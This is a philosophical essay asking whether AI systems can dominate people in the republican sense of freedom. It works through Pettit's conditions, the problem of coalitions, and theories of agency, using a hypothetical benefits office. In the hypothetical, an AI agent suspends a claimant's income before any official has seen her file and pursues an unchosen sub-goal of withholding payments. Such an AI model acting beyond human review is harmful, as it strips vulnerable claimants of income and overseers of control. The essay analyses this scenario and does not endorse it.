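# Can an AI System Itself Be a Dominator? Republican Freedom and Artificial Agents

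## What republicans mean by domination

Republicanism, in political philosophy, is a family of views on which being free means having no master. It is unrelated to the American Republican Party. Its writers run from Cicero in ancient Rome through Machiavelli in Florence and James Harrington in seventeenth-century England to the American founders. In recent decades, the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit have rebuilt their ideas into a modern theory centered on domination. A person is dominated when someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices, whether or not that power is ever used.

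The word "domination" comes from Roman law and politics. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces it to *dominatio*, the Latin name for the relation that made a slave depend on the will of a *dominus*, or master. Its opposite was *libertas*, the standing of a citizen who could make a range of legally protected choices as they wished, whatever anyone else wanted.

### The kind master

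Republicans usually explain domination by asking whether a slave with a kind master is free. The law lets the master whip or confine the slave as he pleases, but he leaves the slave alone, year after year.

On one very influential view, a slave is largely free if nobody interferes with him. Isaiah Berlin, in his lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", described this "negative" conception of liberty, on which people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. It goes back to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, among others. Republicans answer that the slave is still unfree, because he can act only with his master's permission. Cicero thought this was the worst part of slavery. *Are Workers Dominated?* (O'Shea 2019) quotes a passage in which he grants that a master may happen not to be oppressive, but adds that "he can be so should he wish".

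The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes some awkward results of the rival view that freedom is just the absence of interference. On that view, a kind master's slaves are freer than a brutal master's, when it seems more natural to call them better off. A slave who learns to keep his master happy, and is interfered with less and less as a result, must also be growing freer, although nothing about his position has changed. Joseph Priestley applied the same reasoning to whole peoples in 1769, when he wrote that the lightly governed American colonies lived in servitude because the power that could take one penny from them could also take their last.

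Berlin pictured a free choice as a set of open doors, including doors the person doesn't want to go through. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) adds a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but can shut any of them whenever he likes. Whoever walks through does so because the doorkeeper allows it. Pettit sees the same relation in a marriage where law or custom gives the husband powers that his wife lacks, and in a job where the employer can fire people at will, even if the husband is devoted, the employer is indulgent, or either would rather not have the power.

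Republicans worry about having someone else as a master. Talk of masters can also suggest a different concern, Berlin's "positive" liberty, which *Digital Domination* (2025), a paper on republican liberty and artificial intelligence, describes as mastering one's own desires and emotions.

Ian Carter, Matthew Kramer and others object that non-domination is only an obscure name for *secure* non-interference. In their view, what is wrong with the slave's position is the risk that his master will change. Republicans reply that a master of exceptionally good character is still a master, even if his character makes that risk very small. The two ideals also recommend different remedies, since improving the master's character could reduce the risk, whereas republicans want to take away his power. The republican reply will not persuade anyone who thinks that danger is all that is wrong with the well-treated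 slave's position, so much of the theory depends on how one reacts to that single case.

### Pettit's three conditions

The best-known definition comes from Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism*. Someone dominates another person, on this definition, to the extent that they have

1. the capacity to interfere,
2. on an arbitrary basis,
3. in certain choices open to that person.

For Pettit, a person can interfere with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a worse version (the same option with a penalty attached), or misrepresenting it through lies or manipulation. An offer normally isn't interference, because it adds an option that the other person can turn down. Refusing to make an offer is normally harmless for the same reason, but there are exceptions. O'Shea cites Pettit's case of a pharmacist who, for no good reason, refuses to sell someone an urgently needed medicine. The refusal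 counts as interference because it leaves the sick person worse off than the accepted baseline. O'Shea objects that in many real disputes, especially at work, people don't agree on the baseline.

To dominate you, an agent must already have the capacity to interfere with you. Critics have argued that on the republican view everyone dominates everyone, since any crowd of strangers might one day gang up on any individual. Pettit replies that you are under an agent's power if it exists now and can interfere with you if it so decides, as a master can with a slave. If an agent with such power might come into being but does not yet exist, you face only a risk of domination. Strangers pose only this risk as long as they have no understanding among them.

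The "certain choices" are mainly what republicans call the basic liberties: speaking one's mind, associating with others, moving house, changing jobs, managing one's own affairs. By Pettit's rule of thumb, the "eyeball test", people have enough protection in these liberties if they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. The phrase "to the extent that" matters because domination comes in degrees. For example, an employer who must give notice and reasons dominates less than one who doesn't have to give either.

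Republicans call power arbitrary when the people subject to it cannot effectively direct or check it. "Arbitrary" is the word in the definition of domination that misleads people most, and Pettit now prefers "uncontrolled". Arbitrary power need not be random, since a slave who can predict his master perfectly is still at his mercy. It need not be unjust either, because the definition is supposed to describe a power without judging it morally. Discretion alone does not make power arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on republicanism gives the example of the Federal Reserve, to which Congress has delegated wide discretion. This makes nobody less free if the bank has to answer for pursuing publicly known goals by permitted means. In an example of Pettit's, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however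 hard she begs. Bob can now frustrate her wishes, but his power over her is not arbitrary because he does so on her instructions. An explanation alone gives people much less control than Andrea has. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, imagines a dictator who tells his subjects exactly when, how and why he will interfere with them. They are better informed, but they have no more control over him than before.

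Republicans call domination by private parties, such as masters, husbands and employers, *dominium*, and domination by the state *imperium*. The remedy for private domination is largely law, but a state strong enough to enforce the law could itself dominate people. Republicans therefore want citizens to share control over what the state does, through elections, courts, a free press and the right to contest decisions. A government that its people control in this way can tax and fine them without dominating them, while even a mild government dominates them if they do not control it.

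Pettit's three conditions describe a kind of power and the choices it applies to, but not what sort of thing can hold it. Pettit limits that with the word "someone", and elsewhere he says explicitly that a dominator must be an agent, individual or collective. An agent here is anything that forms beliefs and goals and acts on them, so a company or a state can qualify as well as a human being.

### A benefits office run in three ways

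In a hypothetical case, a public office pays a monthly benefit to people on low incomes. One woman has received it on time every month for six years. She relies on it to rent a flat and has turned down a job with an employer she distrusted. The office can run its payments in three ways.

**(a) A fixed table of rules.** Officials have written a table that sets an amount for a single adult, an amount for each child, and an income above which nothing is paid. A computer looks up the claimant's details in the table and pays or refuses accordingly. The same details always give the same result, and anyone with the table could check it by hand.

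**(b) A trained risk score.** Engineers run a program over the office's records of past claims, both fraudulent and honest. The program adjusts many numerical weights until the resulting formula separates the two kinds reasonably well. The formula gives each new claim a score, say between 0 and 100, and payment stops automatically if the score is above a cut-off the office picked. People chose the data and the cut-off, but nobody wrote the rule that links this woman's details to her score, and it may be too complicated for anyone to state in words.

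**(c) An AI agent.** The office gives an AI system a general task, such as finding and stopping improper payments, and software tools that let it search bank and tax records, write to landlords, question claimants and suspend payments. No one specifies the steps. The system plans how to handle each case, revises the plan as results come in, and may suspend the woman's payments before any official has opened her file. Engineers call this kind of system an "AI agent", whether or not it is an agent in the philosophers' sense.

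Governments have already come close to (b). According to Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist*, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used to suspend payments automatically when its AI fraud detector flagged an account as suspicious, but it later dropped the policy. According to Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, the Dutch state tracked welfare benefits with automated systems and little human involvement. More than 20,000 families were falsely accused of fraud, and the affair helped bring down the government in 2021. Arrangement (c) is further off in this field. The consultancy Deloitte, which is not a neutral party, promotes AI agents for fraud investigation in public health programmes, but as an aid to human investigators and reviewers.

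Two of Pettit's conditions are fairly easy to apply to the office. Stopping the woman's money is interference because she has a legal claim to it, so the office would be taking away options she had, not merely declining to offer new ones. The choices at stake, where to live and whom to work for, are among the basic liberties. Her payments have always arrived, but this does not settle whether she is dominated, any more than the kind master's good record did. We still have to determine whether the power over her payments is arbitrary, and whose power it is.

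### The argument that AI cannot dominate

There is a short argument that it cannot be the AI's:

1. Only an agent with a will can dominate.
2. AI systems have no will.
3. So AI systems cannot dominate.

Pettit and other republicans hold that only an agent with a will, meaning the capacity to choose one course over another for its own ends, can dominate. Their reason, roughly, is that domination is a relation to another agent and so differs from bad luck. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) write that automated systems "are not agents, and have neither wills nor intentions", and so cannot dominate on Pettit's conception. They welcome this conclusion. A claimant who faces a human official depends on that official's discretion and perhaps on his mood, and they argue that, under the right conditions, replacing him with an automated system leaves her with one fewer person who could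 dominate her.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The premises may also be more plausible for some of the three arrangements than for others. Hardly anyone would say that a table of rules has a will, but it is harder to defend denying one to a system that plans an investigation and carries it out. Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that the AI is not the woman's master, and she might still have one.

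Suppose her payments stop one night and no official has looked at her case. One could give four verdicts on her position.

- *The AI system dominates her.* It has the power to cut off her income, she cannot check that power, and it is enough of an agent to count as the one who holds it.
- *People dominate her through the AI.* The power belongs to the minister, the managers or the firm that built the software, and the system transmits or enlarges it, as a whip does for the hand that holds it.
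- *A structure dominates her.* On this view, which Pettit rejects, laws, markets and institutions can themselves dominate without any agent who does so.
- *Nobody dominates her.* She may be the victim of a mistake, and of real hardship, but she is not under anyone's uncontrolled power.

Writers on the subject do not always distinguish domination by an AI system from domination by the people behind it. Maas holds that AI systems in sectors such as health care and public administration have arbitrary power over citizens' basic liberties, which seems to make the AI itself a dominator. She then describes the power relation as one between citizens and AI systems "including their developers and deployers", and she finds the root cause in broader social structures, particularly gaps in the law. These claims are compatible, since one person can have several masters and a bad law can give them their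 power. But they call for different remedies. If the minister is the master, citizens need more control over the minister. That would be enough for the woman in the flat only if the system that stopped her money has no uncontrolled power of its own.

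## Why a dominator is thought to need a will

The short argument that AI cannot dominate starts from the premise that only an agent with a will can dominate. Pettit shares this premise with Frank Lovett, a political theorist who has worked with him on republican theory. Lovett writes that "to be dominated is to have a master" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination*, 2018). There has to be a master, who may be one person or several people acting together.

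In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) build the requirement of a will into their definition of freedom. A person is free in a choice so far as no other individual or suitably organised group can interfere in it *voluntarily* and without being controlled. "Voluntarily" rules out things that merely get in the person's way, such as a fallen tree, which can block a road but can't decide which drivers to let through. Lovett and Pettit allow that laws and customs dominate in a derived sense, by giving some people power over others, but some of their critics think that structures dominate in their own right.

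There are three reasons for thinking that a dominator must be an agent:

- Weather and disease limit what we can do without dominating us.
- To be dominated is to be exposed to what someone else might come to want, so there must be something whose wants could change.
- Domination is a complaint, and a complaint is against someone.

The point about complaints depends partly on whether a dominator must be open to blame, which is a separate question. We can assess the points about nature and changing wants without answering that question.

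### Weather and disease

Domination is something that goes wrong between people, so we call a flood or an illness a master only metaphorically. A flood can cut off a village for a month, and an illness can keep someone in bed for years. Either may take away more options than a lazy master would, but we would be vulnerable to both however well other people treated us.

Republicans still care about misfortunes of this kind. Pettit mentions people born with little capacity to earn a living and people whose hard-won skills are made useless by new technology. He thinks the state should support both groups, partly because others could otherwise exploit their need to push them into contracts that leave them dominated. On this view, a machine that eliminates a worker's trade does not dominate her, but she may soon be dominated by the only employer still willing to hire her.

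The comparison with nature gives limited support to the claim that a dominator must be an agent. A flood differs from a master in that nobody made it, it has no aims, and it takes no account of who is in its path. The example suggests that at least one of these differences matters, but not which one. If floods can't dominate because they are natural, then anything people have made might be able to dominate, including a legal code or a market. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that social structures, unlike the weather, are the contingent result of human activity, and that the weather example therefore doesn't settle whether domination needs a specific dominator.

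In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) distinguishes the capacity to act intentionally from the power of a non-rational force such as the sea. He also suggests that ant colonies may have collective abilities even if no ant intends anything. If the lack of aims is what matters, a colony's power to empty a householder's larder is like the sea's power, provided that nothing in the colony has intentions.

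The fixed table of rules at the benefits office is man-made, but like the sea, it pursues nothing. The AI agent has a task, keeps track of the claimant's circumstances, and changes its approach when she opens a new bank account. Whether or not this amounts to having intentions, the AI agent resembles the sea much less than the table does.

### What another might come to want

The case of the kind master provides a stronger reason. Lovett and Pettit think that a free person needs protection that would hold even if her own preferences changed and, more importantly, even if the other party's preferences about how she should choose changed. A kind master may let his slave go out, but if he came to want the slave indoors, the slave would have to stay in. A citizen protected by the law can go out whatever her neighbour wants.

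Lovett and Pettit want non-interference to be as probable as possible in *each* scenario, including the one where the powerful party is hostile, regardless of how probable that scenario is.

This reasoning applies only to something whose preferences could be different. We can imagine heavier rain, but rain has no preference about whether the villagers go to market.

A test that Simpson takes from the philosopher Niko Kolodny makes the idea more precise. Kolodny proposed it on the republicans' behalf without endorsing it. To find out whether B has power over A, we suppose that B wills to interfere with A, and we hold everything else fixed as far as possible, including what everyone else wants. If B then interferes, the power is B's own. If not, B needs someone else's cooperation.

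We can apply the test to the benefits office by imagining that the AI agent's assessment of the woman becomes unfavourable while the minister, the managers and the engineers all want exactly what they want now. The agent has the power to stop her payments if they would then stop, but not if an official would first have to approve the suspension and would refuse. The test can't be applied to the fixed table, because the table changes only if an official rewrites it, and that would involve a change in what the official wants. The trained risk score is a harder case. Its formula changes when engineers retrain it on new data, but it is doubtful that a different formula amounts to a different want.

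The test assumes that the AI agent has a will, so it cannot show that the agent has one. It can only separate power that belongs to the agent from power that depends on other people.

Pettit also requires a dominator to be *aware* of its power, although the person it dominates need not be. His reason is that an agent that doesn't know it has certain means can't use them to interfere. A man who doesn't know that he holds the only key to his neighbour's house, for example, has the material means of locking her out but can't do so at will. If "aware" means "conscious", then an unconscious machine dominates nobody. But a system that lists "suspend payment" among its available actions, and can select that action when it serves its task, seems to have the knowledge that this practical reason requires.

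The case of a human master suggests that a dominator's ultimate goals do not also have to be able to change. A slaveholder might care only about money for his whole life. His slaves would still be exposed to his will, because what he wants done with them depends on the price of cotton. Similarly, a system with the permanent goal of stopping improper payments might leave a claimant alone for six years and then, on new information, decide to cut her off.

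### The coalition problem

If domination is exposure to what others might come to want, it seems far too common. Any crowd that might gang up on a person would already dominate her, an objection that the political theorist Keith Dowding named the "coalition problem". Even kings and generals would be unfree. Philosophers now call this problem "cheap domination". If domination is an unavoidable part of social life, it makes little sense to complain of it as an injustice.

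Marilyn Friedman, a feminist critic of Pettit, proposes that only actual or attempted interference should count as domination. This would solve the problem, but it would also imply that the kind master does not dominate his slave. Republicans who think he does rely on Pettit's distinction between a power that exists now and one that might come into being, so they have to explain when a group's power already exists.

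The students in an ordinary class could easily stop their professor from teaching if they all chose to. Pettit and the philosopher Christian List replied to Dowding that a group dominates only if it is a *group agent*, organised so that it forms common judgments, keeps to reasonably coherent purposes and coordinates its members' efforts. A company does this through a hierarchy of managers who can promote or dismiss people. On this view, the students don't dominate the professor even if they all loathe her, because they remain a collection of individuals. They would dominate her if they had agreed to drive her off campus the next time she set an unexpected quiz.

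Simpson argues that republicans cannot stop there, because they think citizens escape domination by their government only if they have the power to resist it, through protest and, in the extreme case, revolution. But a country's citizens are not a group agent. They disagree about most things, and nobody has the authority to speak for all of them. If they have the power to resist, they have it as what Simpson calls a *team*, a set of people who can act jointly without the organisation of a company. He borrows an example from Pettit, in which holidaymakers on a beach link arms to reach a swimmer in trouble. None of them could save her alone, but even before they form a chain, it would be wrong to say that they cannot save her together.

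Simpson then describes a slave with three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave by himself, but any two together are. In the first version, one master is ready to attack and the other two are benevolent. Simpson thinks that each benevolent master plainly dominates the slave, who would come to harm if either of them decided to join the attack. In the second version, all three are benevolent. Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated, since he would still be wise to flatter his masters, and only their own wills hold them back.

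His real-life counterpart to the slave is a Dalit (a member of the group the Indian caste system treats as untouchable) who draws water from a shared well. If the villagers have sincerely given up caste prejudice, the Dalit no longer thinks about being attacked. But only the villagers' moral convictions have changed, and republicans say good character is not enough to make anyone free.

Simpson concludes that nobody can be free in the republican sense, whether or not people already have a joint power before they join forces. If they do, citizens can control their government, but sets of them also dominate every individual. If they don't, nothing stops the state from dominating everyone.

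Lovett and Pettit reply that a merely possible team usually lacks the ability to act. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Two attackers could overpower her, though one could not. Suppose two men who live nearby would each like to join someone else in attacking her. They can't do so unless each knows that the other wants to, each knows that the other knows, and both can see a way to do it, such as a time and place to meet. In a healthy society, finding out is also dangerous, since a man who sounds out a stranger about attacking joggers is likely to be reported or shunned. The woman therefore does not need to win the favour of every possible pair of men in the neighbourhood.

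Some groups have already overcome these obstacles. Lovett and Pettit describe a Black customer entering a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The other customers are all white, and each knows that the rest will back up anyone who tells him to leave. They can throw him out whenever they like, so they dominate him even if they let him drink his coffee. Lovett calls a group like this a "latent team" because its members have solved their coordination problem, or are just about to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet. Each diner can expect the staff and the other diners to help get rid of him. By contrast, a student who charges the lectern can't expect the rest of the class to follow, so the professor has little to fear.

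Lovett and Pettit use the same idea to escape Simpson's dilemma. In a country with strong civic groups and a memory of successful protest, people know that others will join them against a government that abuses the constitution. They don't expect others to join them in attacking a citizen chosen at random, and anyone who called for such an attack would probably face opposition. The public can therefore be ready to act against the government without being ready to act against that citizen.

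The reply works well for the professor and the jogger, but less well for the slave with three kind masters. Lovett and Pettit admit that a single act of defiance might prompt the masters to join forces, and that the slave may have good reason to fear and flatter them. They maintain that he is not yet dominated, because the power he fears has not yet formed. This is consistent, but it means that a person can have much of a slave's anxiety without being dominated, and that a short conversation between two masters would be enough to make him dominated. Kolodny objects that the masters' failure to realise what they could do together is hardly an external constraint on them, and that they are likely to realise it. Pettit accepts that they may well do so, but says that this only makes future domination likely.

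It is partly a matter of judgment how close a group must be to acting before it already has a power. In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Moen (2023) concludes that republican freedom might be possible, but that the protection it requires is too vaguely defined to say for certain.

### How much of a will is enough

Because of this debate, republicans have had to say how small or short-lived a will an agent can have and still dominate others. In 2019, Lovett and Pettit arranged collections of people on a scale. A multitude is at the bottom. Shoppers whose separate purchases push up the price of bread, for example, affect everyone who eats bread but share no purpose. A team, such as the participants in a boycott, is in the middle. It has an "episodic" will, which means its members can make one or a few decisions together in a narrow range of situations. A group agent, such as a company,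 is at the top. It has an "enduring" will and can decide what to do in unforeseen situations. The boycotters can dominate the producer they target, but only in his choices about selling his goods.

Pettit used to reserve the word "will", strictly speaking, for agents that can cope with an open range of circumstances, but he set that assumption aside in 2026. He now distinguishes agents that make plans from agents that only follow ready-made ones. A local council that works out how to reduce dangers to the public makes plans. The lifeguards it hires follow a ready-made plan for a swimmer caught in a current, another for a swimmer with cramp, and a few more. Pettit thinks the lifeguards could dominate beachgoers too, if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. So an agent can be a dominator even if it only matches situations to a short list of prepared responses.

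### Whether the will must be human

Neither the comparison with nature nor the point about changing wants requires a dominator to be human. Republicans have also long held that companies and states, which are not human beings, can dominate. The argument's first premise therefore does not exclude machines by itself. If a machine cannot dominate, it must be because it has no will, which is the second premise.

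In Kolodny's own theory, the basic wrong is *subordination*, which means ranking below another person in a social hierarchy, rather than domination. He holds that only individual, natural persons can subordinate anyone, because it makes no sense to rank a person below a corporate body. Presumably a machine could not subordinate anyone either. He contrasts this restriction with the republican view, on which "there is no restriction on the sort of will that can dominate". He mentions artificial wills as well as natural ones, though by an artificial person he seems to mean a body such as the state, not a computer.

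Companies and states are made up of human beings, and machines are not. When a company closes a factory, conscious people have made that decision. Republicans who accept companies as dominators therefore need not accept machines. But excluding machines on this ground requires a further argument that a will must be made up of human wills. The case of the kind master doesn't supply one, since the slave's trouble is that his position depends on what something else wants, whatever that thing is made of.

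A machine with no experiences might still have goals, a picture of its surroundings, and the ability to choose actions that serve those goals. Such a machine is unlike the weather because it directs its actions at the people it deals with. It also fits the point about changing wants, provided that its aims toward someone could change while everyone else's wishes stayed the same, and that it could then act without their help. If it controls the payments, it doesn't need to find an accomplice, which is the obstacle that protects the jogger. A system that the office might buy next year poses a risk of domination, as strangers in a park do, but it does not yet dominate anyone.

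Such a machine might still not meet the requirement that domination be a complaint against someone, if complaints can only be made against things that can answer for what they do.

Simpson remarks in passing that machines may one day protect people from interference "unintentionally", so that nobody's safety would depend on another's will. He thinks people cannot do this for one another, because anyone who protects you could decide to stop. His suggestion works only for machines without a will. If a machine could come to want something else, the people it protected would be safe only as long as it remained well disposed to them.

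## When an artificial system counts as an agent

The second premise of the short argument is that AI systems have no will. Only agents have ends of their own to guide their choices, so anything that is not an agent has no will. Sparks and Jayaram argue this way when they deny that automated systems are agents at all. If they are right, the premise holds for every system the benefits office might buy. But if some systems are agents, defenders of the premise have to name something else that a will requires and these systems lack.

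### List and Pettit's robot

Christian List and Philip Pettit proposed a test of agency in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, quotes the three features they require. An agent

1. has representational states, which depict how things are in its environment,
2. has motivational states, which specify how it requires things to be, and
3. can process these states so that it intervenes suitably when its environment does not match what it requires.

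*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) describes the three conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) illustrates them with the simple case of a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it. The conditions are functional, meaning that they concern what the states do. A belief can be a pattern in a brain, an entry in a company's minutes or a value in a computer's memory, as long as it tracks the surroundings and guides behaviour.

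List and Pettit's example of an agent is a robot that only keeps the objects on a flat surface upright. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) explains how it would work. Sensors scan a table for any glass, cup or bottle lying on its side. When they detect one, the robot rolls towards it, grasps it and lifts it, adjusting its movements to the object's size, shape, distance and direction. In some lighting it may misjudge where a bottle is, and it may knock a glass near the edge onto the floor. Such errors don't stop it from counting as an agent, because Pettit requires an agent to be reliable only in normal circumstances.

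A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but Pettit finds it implausible to call it an agent. The sunflower copes with only one sort of change, the angle of the sun, whereas the robot has to find a different way of reaching its goal for each object it meets. Pettit admits that he is relying on intuition about how much variation is enough, so the definition leaves some cases unclear. It is also undemanding in other respects, since an agent may have only one goal and may have it because someone designed it that way.

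The example makes it hard to use Pettit's theory to show that AI cannot dominate. Pettit holds that a dominator must be an agent, and he counts a machine that tidies tables as one. The robot dominates nobody because its job gives it no power over anyone's choices. That reason would not apply to a similar machine that controlled people's rent money.

### From companies to programs

Many people who would hesitate to call a robot an agent are happy to say that Microsoft wants to increase its profits. List thinks this is literally true, and not just shorthand for what its managers and shareholders want. The argument's first premise is that we cannot make sense of what some organisations do unless we treat them as agents. The second is that if we need to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property. Physicists believe in gravity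 on much the same grounds. Economists explain firms, and some theorists of international relations explain states, with the rational choice models they use for individuals. List suggests that a profit-maximising firm fits those models better than any human being does.

A company has no single mind that holds its beliefs and goals. According to the parity argument, if a company can still be an agent because it meets the three conditions, then a program that meets them should be one too, unless the two differ in a relevant way. List even describes a company as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

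Unlike an AI system, a company consists of people, who already have minds, so its agency may be nothing more than theirs. List and Pettit's answer depends on formal results about voting, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a panel of three must pay a claimant if she lives in the district and has a low income, and must otherwise refuse.

| | Does she live here? | Is her income low? | Should we pay? |
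|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but following the majority on every question would commit the panel to saying that the claimant meets both requirements and should not be paid. To avoid this inconsistency, the panel has to depart from the majority on at least one question. It might vote on the two requirements and then draw the conclusion that follows. It would then pay her even though two of its three members think it should refuse. With more members and more questions, a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. List and Pettit therefore think we cannot simply infer what a group believes about a matter from what most of its members believe about it.

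No comparable theorem shows that an AI system's goals are distinct from those of the people behind it, and List says that none is needed. A company's attitudes are determined by its members' attitudes and its rules for combining them, so there is a real question whether the company has any attitudes beyond those of its members. Engineers and operators influence an AI system, but its attitudes are not made up of theirs. List compares them to parents, who greatly influence how their daughter turns out but are not the ones acting when she acts as an adult. Once it is running, an AI system may also need much less human participation than a company, which can do nothing unless some of its members act.

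This reply shows that a system can be separate from its makers, but not that it is an agent, since a bridge is also separate from its engineers. A critic can add that a company understands its actions only because its staff do. Pettit holds that human groups become agents only when their members knowingly go along with what the group requires of them, even if they do so because they have no other job to go to. But he does not make this a condition of agency in general. He says that an ant colony or a beehive acts for discernible goals as a single animal does, although the insects carry out their tasks more or less mechanically. If a colony can be an agent without members who understand its purposes, a program's lack of such members cannot rule it out as an agent.

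The parity argument removes a prejudice in favour of companies, but we still have to check whether each AI system meets the conditions for agency. List does not expect every system to meet them, and thinks some of the more limited ones are better viewed as advanced tools.

### The trouble with thermostats

Checking is difficult because the inside of a trained program is a mass of numbers, none of them labelled "belief" or "goal". Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, thought we could settle the matter from outside. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. A cook who predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner takes the *physical stance*, relying on how materials behave. Someone who sets an alarm clock takes the *design stance*, expecting it to ring at the set time because it was made to do so, whether it runs on a spring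 or a battery. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, a chess player might reason that the computer will not take her knight because it knows it would then lose its rook.

Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably, and in enough detail, is a believer in the fullest sense. Whether the predictions come true is a matter of fact, so on his view belief does not depend on the observer's opinion. But the strategy also works on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough. Dennett accepts this, and also applies the strategy to clams, apple trees and lightning. If that is enough for agency, the second premise is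 false, but only trivially, because even the thermostat in the benefits office would be an agent.

One way to avoid this problem is to treat the stance as evidence. For List, an agent is a system that meets the three conditions, and success in predicting a system as if it were an agent is a good sign that it meets them. Because this sign can mislead, we can still say that the thermostat is predictable for some simpler reason, although this gives us no way to recognise such cases.

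Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes that we may explain something's behaviour by its beliefs and desires only if this brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He calls this the "unity condition". A sea creature that waves its tentacles and then brings them towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water doesn't meet the condition. That description covers all the facts, and adding that the creature wants food explains nothing more. An animal that gets food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, does meet it. Its situations have in common only that it can do something in them to get food, and its movements only that they tend to get it, so a description that left out food would miss the pattern. We can also predict that the animal will go after a rabbit without knowing which movements it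 will make.

Bennett's test allows for mistakes. An animal that snaps at a piece of bark the size and shape of a fly may still be after flies, so its situations only have to resemble those in which it could get food. He also insists that the test does not depend on whether a thing is natural or man-made, so an elaborate machine could pass. The thermostat fails because it has one kind of input and one kind of output, and "when the temperature drops below the setting, the switch closes" fully explains its behavior.

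The unity condition comes in degrees, and so does agency on most accounts that take machines seriously. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher that they updated in July 2026, list seven capacities that a system may have to a greater or lesser extent:

- representing its surroundings, its own state and the actions open to it
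- having goals and directing its resources at them
- estimating how well each available action would serve those goals
- selecting and starting an action on that basis
- planning sequences of actions and monitoring its own progress
- learning from the gap between what it expected and what happened
- doing all this more or less without outside control

Some see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner is a modest sort of agent when it maps a room and responds to dust, or that a sponge larva is one when it swims towards light and looks for a place to settle. Others would draw the line higher. This disagreement matters little for the question of domination, because it concerns very simple systems that few people have reason to fear or try to please.

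### Goals that come from someone else

Some philosophers think this approach leaves out the most important part of agency. Dai calls it the "mechanistic" view and grants that many AI systems count as agents under it. For instance, a robot arm controlled by an AI model represents a kitchen through its camera, has the task of moving a bowl to the sink, and moves it. Dai contrasts this with a "volitional" view, which she takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, on which an agent makes decisions according to its own desires. On the mechanistic view, human beings are set apart by how well they can represent possibilities and calculate the best means to their ends. Taylor doubts this, and on his view better calculation would not bring a machine any closer to being an agent.

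The definition of a will contains the same idea, since it refers to an agent's *own* ends. But a desire might fail to be an agent's own in two different ways. It might come from someone else, or the agent might not care about it.

Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* develops the point about origins. Its main example is a program that monitors people's mental health. The program learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it, and it may suggest a helpline or, if the evidence is unclear, overestimate the danger to be safe. It can form intermediate goals, but the goal that explains its behaviour, improving people's mental health, belongs to the people who designed, studied and approved it. By contrast, we can explain an animal's goals by survival and reproduction, without mentioning anyone's plans for it.

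Popa thinks some AI systems have "minimal agency", even if they have no mental representations. On this account, which she adopts from the cognitive scientist Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, an agent must be distinct from its surroundings, do something by itself, and do it according to some goal or norm. In her view, these systems still lack the fuller agency of human adults, who act on goals of their own. Her argument is therefore consistent with the second premise if a will requires this fuller agency, but it gives up the claim that AI systems are not agents.

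Whether a borrowed goal can support a will depends on why the goal's origin should matter. Dennett also came to think that origin matters, though he drew a different conclusion from it. According to Bennett, he held that a machine has particular desires and beliefs only because of what its owners want it for, and that animals have theirs only because of what evolution selected them for. Bennett points out that people explained animals' behavior by their desires for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. To know what an animal wants, we need to know how it behaves, and would behave, in various surroundings. How it came to behave that way is a separate question. If he is right about animals, it is hard to see why machines should be different.

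Companies raise the same difficulty for Popa. Founders write a company's purposes into its charter, and the company may pursue them long after the founders have died. We do not usually say that these are still the founders' goals. Popa could answer that a company's directors can amend the charter, whereas the monitoring program cannot decide to switch from mental health to predicting the weather. This difference is real, but it concerns whether a system can revise its goals rather than where those goals came from. A company whose charter nobody could amend would still seem to be pursuing goals.

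Popa's view remains a fairly accurate description of current systems. She cites a 2019 review which found that most approaches to autonomous AI did not produce systems that identified their own goals. Chai and Railton still say that people mostly set the goals of AI agents, which are free to choose only sub-goals and plans. But they add that the idea of agency does not require this limit. Animals and people revise their ultimate goals as well as their sub-goals, because an agent with fixed responses adapts badly to new circumstances.

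Sub-goals can also matter more than the word suggests. Suppose the benefits office tells its AI agent to stop improper payments, and the agent adopts the sub-goal of getting each landlord to confirm the tenancy, suspending payment until the landlord does. The woman in the flat depends on that sub-goal, which no official chose. Popa would presumably say that suspending an honest claimant is a failure by the standard of the office's own goal, and that the designers should correct it. She treats a mistaken all-clear from the monitoring program as a sign that the program needs better programming or training. Judging a system by its intended purpose is a sensible way to decide who should fix what, but the woman's position depends on what the system is actually doing.

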